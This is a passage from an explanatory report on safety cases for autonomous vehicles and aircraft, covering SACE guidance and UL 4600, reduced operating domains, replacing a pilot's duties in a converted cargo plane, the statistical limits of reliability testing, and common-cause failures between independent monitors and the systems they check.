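A reduced operating domain is a narrower set of conditions in which a machine may operate, often after it has lost some of its abilities. In SACE's example, a driverless shuttle whose long-range sensors have failed slows down and takes its passengers to a safe place using only its short-range sensors. If the short-range sensors reach 20 metres ahead, and the shuttle takes half a second to react and then slows by 3 metres per second every second, it can stop within that distance from about 34 kilometres per hour. A limit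 of 30 kilometres per hour would therefore leave a small margin. The safety case would need evidence for the sensor range, the reaction time and the braking rate, including on a wet road.

A machine can also stay in its normal conditions and do less. SACE gives the example of a car in roadworks that keeps its lane but hands the rest of the driving to a person. If no person can take over, the car can give up only the tasks that are safe to leave undone.

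SACE leaves the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others. The guidance cites a Law Commission consultation on whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority. Hawkins and colleagues also point out that the engineers who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people who bear it. They therefore ask for a record of which risks each group is prepared to accept.

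### Leaving the intended conditions

A machine may leave its operational design domain because conditions change suddenly, as when a road floods, or because it fails to detect a gradual change. Often it cannot measure the relevant condition directly. A car with a limit on rainfall, for example, may have to infer how hard it is raining from the speed of its automatic wipers. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres per hour might use 12 as its limit, to allow for errors and delays in measurement.

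Engineers have to consider what happens if the machine detects the boundary too early, too late or not at all, or switches rapidly back and forth across it. Tests can cover only some combinations of speed, weather and light, so SACE also recommends simulation and analysis.

A machine that leaves its intended operating conditions needs a strategy for reducing the risk. Often the safest course is to return to those conditions, as when a submersible that has sunk too deep rises again. A car cannot change extreme weather, so it needs another plan. A satellite in trouble can enter a safe mode, in which it turns its solar panels to the Sun, points its antenna at the ground and waits for commands. An aircraft in trouble still has to fly and land, so engineers have to verify that its automation works even in conditions they may have excluded because they had too little evidence about them.

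SACE allows the machine to hand over to a person, but lists several ways this can go wrong. It cites evidence that a driver can take about 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over, during which a car at 110 kilometres per hour travels more than a kilometre. A person who misunderstands what the machine is doing may override a safe action. If it is unclear who has authority, the person and the machine may act on different assumptions about who is in control.

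People who don't operate the machine can also affect its safety. A delivery robot may depend on someone to load it properly, and an insulin pump's alarms should not needlessly distract nurses from other patients. SACE requires engineers to define these responsibilities at the start, so the safety case doesn't rely on help that nobody has agreed to give.

### UL 4600

SACE covers only the work before a machine enters service, whereas UL 4600 covers the vehicle's whole life, including maintenance, software updates and retirement. UL (2023), the standards organisation that publishes UL 4600, assumes in the current edition that the vehicle operates without human supervision. If a safety case relied on a driver, supervisor or remote driver to prevent accidents, the company would need another method to show that these people were effective, because the standard does not cover their contribution.

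According to UL's summary, the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for safety. Its clauses come with "prompt elements", which are topics for engineers to consider. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that these range from mandatory to recommended, with a separate category for pitfalls. The standard's scope includes strange situations, such as UL's example of a driverless car that is the first to enter a farm field serving as an overflow car park, with cows, hay bales and no lane markings.

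Engineers may exclude a situation from the operational design domain, but they must argue that the exclusion is safe. A company that excludes snow still has to deal with snow that nobody forecast. In UL's example, the company argues that the car can stop in its lane despite the snow, and that surprise snow is rare enough in that location for occasional stops to be acceptable. If surprise snow stopped the car on one journey in 50,000, and one such stop in 200 injured somebody, the company would have to defend a risk of one injury in 10 million journeys.

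UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements attached to claims in the safety case. Each has a threshold, and if the measurement crosses it, the claim fails. A company may not rely only on lagging indicators, which count events such as crashes. It must also use leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a backup system, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt.

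UN Regulation No. 185 will require safety cases. A US bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would also require them for driverless trucks, according to ULSE, UL's standards arm. Manufacturers would have to show that each truck was at least as safe as one without the automation.

### The implicit controllability pitfall

*The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) explains how engineers who automate an existing car can overlook some of the driver's duties, which may be missing from any description of driving. The car's original designers assessed what would happen if its brakes, lights or engine controls failed. Under ISO 26262, they could often set a lower integrity level for a part if they expected the driver to cope with its failure. Without a driver, those assessments are wrong, even though the parts have not changed. A part that had to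 meet only level B may now need to meet level D, the strictest.

Drivers press harder on the pedal when the brakes lose power assistance, and keep control of the car when a tyre bursts. They pump the brakes themselves when anti-lock braking fails on a slippery road. They choose a path after debris has wrecked the windscreen, and steer to a stop by starlight after an electrical fault puts out the headlights.

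Koopman, Kane and Black advise engineers to find out from the vehicle's maker what the original design assumed a driver would do when something failed. If engineers can't get those assumptions, they have to reconstruct them by working out how each component could fail and what the car would then need to do. They should also study defects reported on similar vehicles. They can then reassign each of the driver's duties. For example, software might steer against the pull of a burst tyre, or the maker might fit run-flat tyres.

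Boeing's grading of MCAS showed the same problem in aviation. Anyone who removed the pilots from an existing aircraft would have to reassess every failure whose grade depended on them.

### A pilotless cargo aircraft

Suppose a company wants to fly parcels between two small airports, over thinly populated country, in a converted single-engine aeroplane with nobody aboard. The aircraft has a radio link, but the safety case does not rely on it. The engineers list what pilots do when something goes wrong, using accident reports, emergency checklists, interviews with pilots and the original failure assessments. For each action, they decide whether software will do it, whether the design or an operating limit will remove the need for it, or whether to accept the risk of doing without it. Part of their list might look like this.

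| What a pilot would do | What replaces the pilot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect an autopilot that steers the wrong way | Design: an independent monitor switches to a simpler flight computer | Tests with deliberate faults, and a search for causes that could disable both |
| Work out which of two conflicting airspeed readings is wrong | Software: compares three different types of sensor | Tests with recorded and artificial faults, including ice on several sensors at once |
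| Lower landing gear that has stuck | Design: landing gear that does not retract | Inspection of the design |
| Turn back from unexpected ice | Operating limit: no departure if the forecast includes ice. Software: diverts at the first sign of it | Records of how often forecasts missed ice, and test flights in icing conditions |
| Avoid an aircraft that is not broadcasting its position | Software: detects aircraft by radar and camera. Operating limit: only quiet airspace | Test encounters with small aircraft, and a traffic survey of the route |
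| Abandon a landing because a vehicle is on the runway | Software: detects the vehicle and climbs away | Trials with vehicles and smaller objects, by day and night |
| Glide to a field after the engine fails | Software, an operating limit on the route, and some accepted risk | Engine records, practice glides and population maps |
| Improvise when no procedure fits | Accepted risk, within an operating limit on the route | Records of what pilots did on earlier flights |

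The landing gear is the easiest entry, because removing a task takes much less evidence than automating it.

The company has to combine several measures to deal with engine failure. Suppose the engine fails once in 100,000 hours. An aircraft that glides 12 metres forward for every metre it descends can travel 36 kilometres from a height of 3,000 metres above the ground. A headwind one-third as fast as the aircraft reduces that to 24 kilometres. The company therefore plans a route that keeps the aircraft within 24 kilometres of an empty field or airstrip at all times.

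If the engine fails once in 100,000 hours, the software then misses the chosen landing site one time in 100, and one miss in ten kills somebody, there will be on average one fatal accident in 100 million hours. The company would ask the regulator to accept that risk. It would support the engine failure rate with the engine maker's service records, the miss rate with about 300 practice glides without a miss, and the chance that a miss kills somebody with a population map. These figures don't cover the first moments after take-off, when the aircraft is too low to reach a chosen site, so the company also needs runways with open land beyond them.

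Improvisation is much harder to replace. Suppose pilots ride along for the first 30,000 hours and take over whenever they think it necessary. The engineers check every intervention against their list and find that it covers them all. They can then be 95 percent confident that the need for an unlisted recovery arises less than once in 10,000 hours. If one in 100 such events would have killed somebody without a pilot, the risk could still be as high as one fatal accident in a million hours, 100 times the risk from engine failure. The true risk may be far lower, but the company cannot show that it is.

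The company could instead choose a route so remote that only one such event in 10,000 would kill anybody, which reduces the upper limit to one fatal accident in 100 million hours. Like a rocket's flight boundary, a remote route protects people whatever causes the failure. But it could prevent the company from serving the towns where most of its customers live.

The trial flights need their own safety case. By Bainbridge's argument, the pilots on board might be least dependable late in the trial, when they seem least needed. Koopman and Osyk (2019) give the same warning about road tests in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

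### What testing can prove

Statistical testing works well for modest reliability claims. If a system fails once in 1,000 trials on average, its chance of passing 3,000 trials in a row is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5 percent. Showing a reliability of 0.999 with 95 percent confidence, as for a rocket's destruct system, therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

For a system that runs continuously, the chance of no failure is *e* to the power −*λt*, where *λ* is the failure rate and *t* the operating time. This chance falls to 5 percent when *λt* is about 3, so showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take a thousand years to fly that many hours. If one failure occurred in that time, the total needed would rise to about 4.7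 billion hours.

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot avoid the need for an impractical amount of testing, including models that predict reliability from how failures become rarer during testing. Littlewood similarly found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest.

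The calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use and that the software does not change. If engineers fix each bug and rerun the same tests until the software passes, they have removed only the bugs those tests can find. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call this the pesticide paradox. Engineers therefore need new tests after each round of fixes. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use one language model to invent difficult scenarios and a second to criticise them before simulation. This method found more hazards than the baseline methods they tried. They also note that SACE encourages simulation but gives little guidance on how to do it.

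Evidence about how engineers developed the software can support a stronger claim. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, start from the engineers' confidence that the software has no faults and so will never fail. If the engineers are 90 percent sure of this, the chance that the software never fails in service is at least 90 percent, and operating without failures raises that chance. After 3 million hours without a failure, the chance of another 3 million without one is at least 97 percent, however often the software would fail if it had faults. The chance of no failure in the next 30 million hours is at least 92 percent.

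The initial 90 percent is the weak point because it is a judgement. Safety-critical software should fail too rarely for anyone to check such judgements against its record, so Littlewood and Strigini proposed experiments to test their theory.

Operating experience from one place may not apply in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a method for counting part of it. If engineers could justify a weight of one quarter, 4 million hours without a failure in one city would count as 1 million in the next. They would need to explain why the cities were that similar, and a single important difference, such as trams, could make the weight too high.

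### Independent monitors and shared failures

Engineers can support a stronger claim by combining two systems and testing each separately. Suppose the cargo aircraft's main software fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and its monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If their failures are independent, an accident happens once in 100 million hours. About 300,000 flight hours and 3,000 trials of the monitor, all without a failure, would support the two figures. Testing the pair together to support the combined figure would take 300 million hours.

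Now suppose that 1 percent of the software's failures also disable the monitor, perhaps because both rely on the same sensor. The monitor still misses one in 1,000 of the rest, so about 1.1 percent of failures end in an accident. That is one accident in about 9 million hours, eleven times the previous rate.

| Failures that disable both systems | Accidents if the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the others | Accidents if the monitor catches all the others |
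|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million hours | None |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 50 million hours | 1 in 100 million hours |
| 1 percent | 1 in 9 million hours | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 10 percent | 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 1 million hours |

If 1 percent of the main software's failures also disable the monitor, improving the monitor itself hardly helps. The company would reduce the risk more by giving the monitor its own sensors and power supply. But to show from experience that fewer than one in 1,000 of the main software's failures also disables the monitor, the company would need to observe about 3,000 such failures and find that the monitor kept working in all of them. If the main software fails once every 100,000 hours, that would take 300 million hours, which is as long as it would take to test the two systems together.

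Having two teams write separate programs does not solve this. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can show that such programs fail independently at the very low failure rates required. SACE suggests also giving each team a different specification. It allows a monitor to use the same inputs as the software it checks, which risks a common-cause failure.

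Sometimes the connection is easy to find. *Other Autonomous Vehicle Safety Argument Observations* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes an emergency stop button wired into the main computer, so a computer fault could disable the button. Engineers can find such connections by tracing every wire, sensor and data source the two systems share.

They can also introduce faults deliberately. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a robotic arm designed to grasp space debris, in which monitors detected faults the researchers had introduced. The experiments also revealed problems on the physical hardware that had not appeared in simulation. Such tests are useful evidence, but they cover only the faults somebody thought to introduce.

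The monitor can also cause accidents. If it wrongly takes over once every 10,000 hours, and one in 10,000 of the resulting diversions ends in a crash, it adds one accident every 100 million hours. It would fail to prevent the same number if its failures were fully independent of those of the system it monitors. EASA would need all these figures to judge delegated oversight, in which a monitor replaces the human overseer.

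### Criticisms of safety cases, and some remedies

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. People who write them set out to show that a machine is safe, so they tend to look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful results favourably. Alauda's failure to consider a broken kill switch may be an example.

Ratiu and colleagues write challenge claims against the claims they consider most uncertain. Each challenge states how the original claim could be wrong, and they then look for evidence that the challenge is true. For the cargo aircraft, one challenge might be that the monitor and the main software depend on the same airspeed sensor. Someone then has to check whether they do, which works best if that person gains nothing from the aircraft's approval.

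Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the company developing the system. The assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team assess the technical arguments. A misunderstanding shared within that team could therefore go undetected in both checks. SACE suggests that a high-risk system may need a design reviewer from another organisation.

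*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 also leaves the author of the safety case to define "safe". A company could therefore write a sound argument for a machine that the public would consider too dangerous. A regulator can prevent this by setting the acceptable risk before the company begins its analysis.

Outsiders often cannot check a company's safety argument, because UL 4600 does not require the company to publish it. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, write that regulators often receive incomplete and optimistic views of risk. Their employer helps companies develop safety cases, so it benefits from demand for better ones. The employer has published the top nine levels of its template, so outsiders can criticise the structure but not the evidence for a particular vehicle.

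A long argument can also give false confidence. If it depends on 20 claims and engineers are 99 percent sure of each, the chance that all 20 are true is only about 82 percent, assuming the doubts are unrelated. A false claim will not necessarily cause an accident, but the engineers should work out which claims could cause one if they were false.

Safety cases also go out of date as software, roads and traffic change. Wagner and Carlan recommend a "live" safety case, which receives new data from the fleet and flags the claims that a change affects. If an indicator shows that a claim is false, the company may have to ground the fleet while it investigates. Wagner and Carlan also warn companies against starting with low standards and expecting later updates to fix the faults.

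Suppose the cargo company has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year. If the main software fails once in 100,000 hours, as claimed, the monitor should handle about three real failures a year. Eight or more would happen by chance only about once in 84 years, so eight in a year is a reasonable threshold for rejecting the claimed rate. The monitor might handle all eight without anyone being hurt, and the company would then have a strong financial reason to raise the threshold instead of grounding its aircraft. The regulator should therefore have to approve any change to the threshold.
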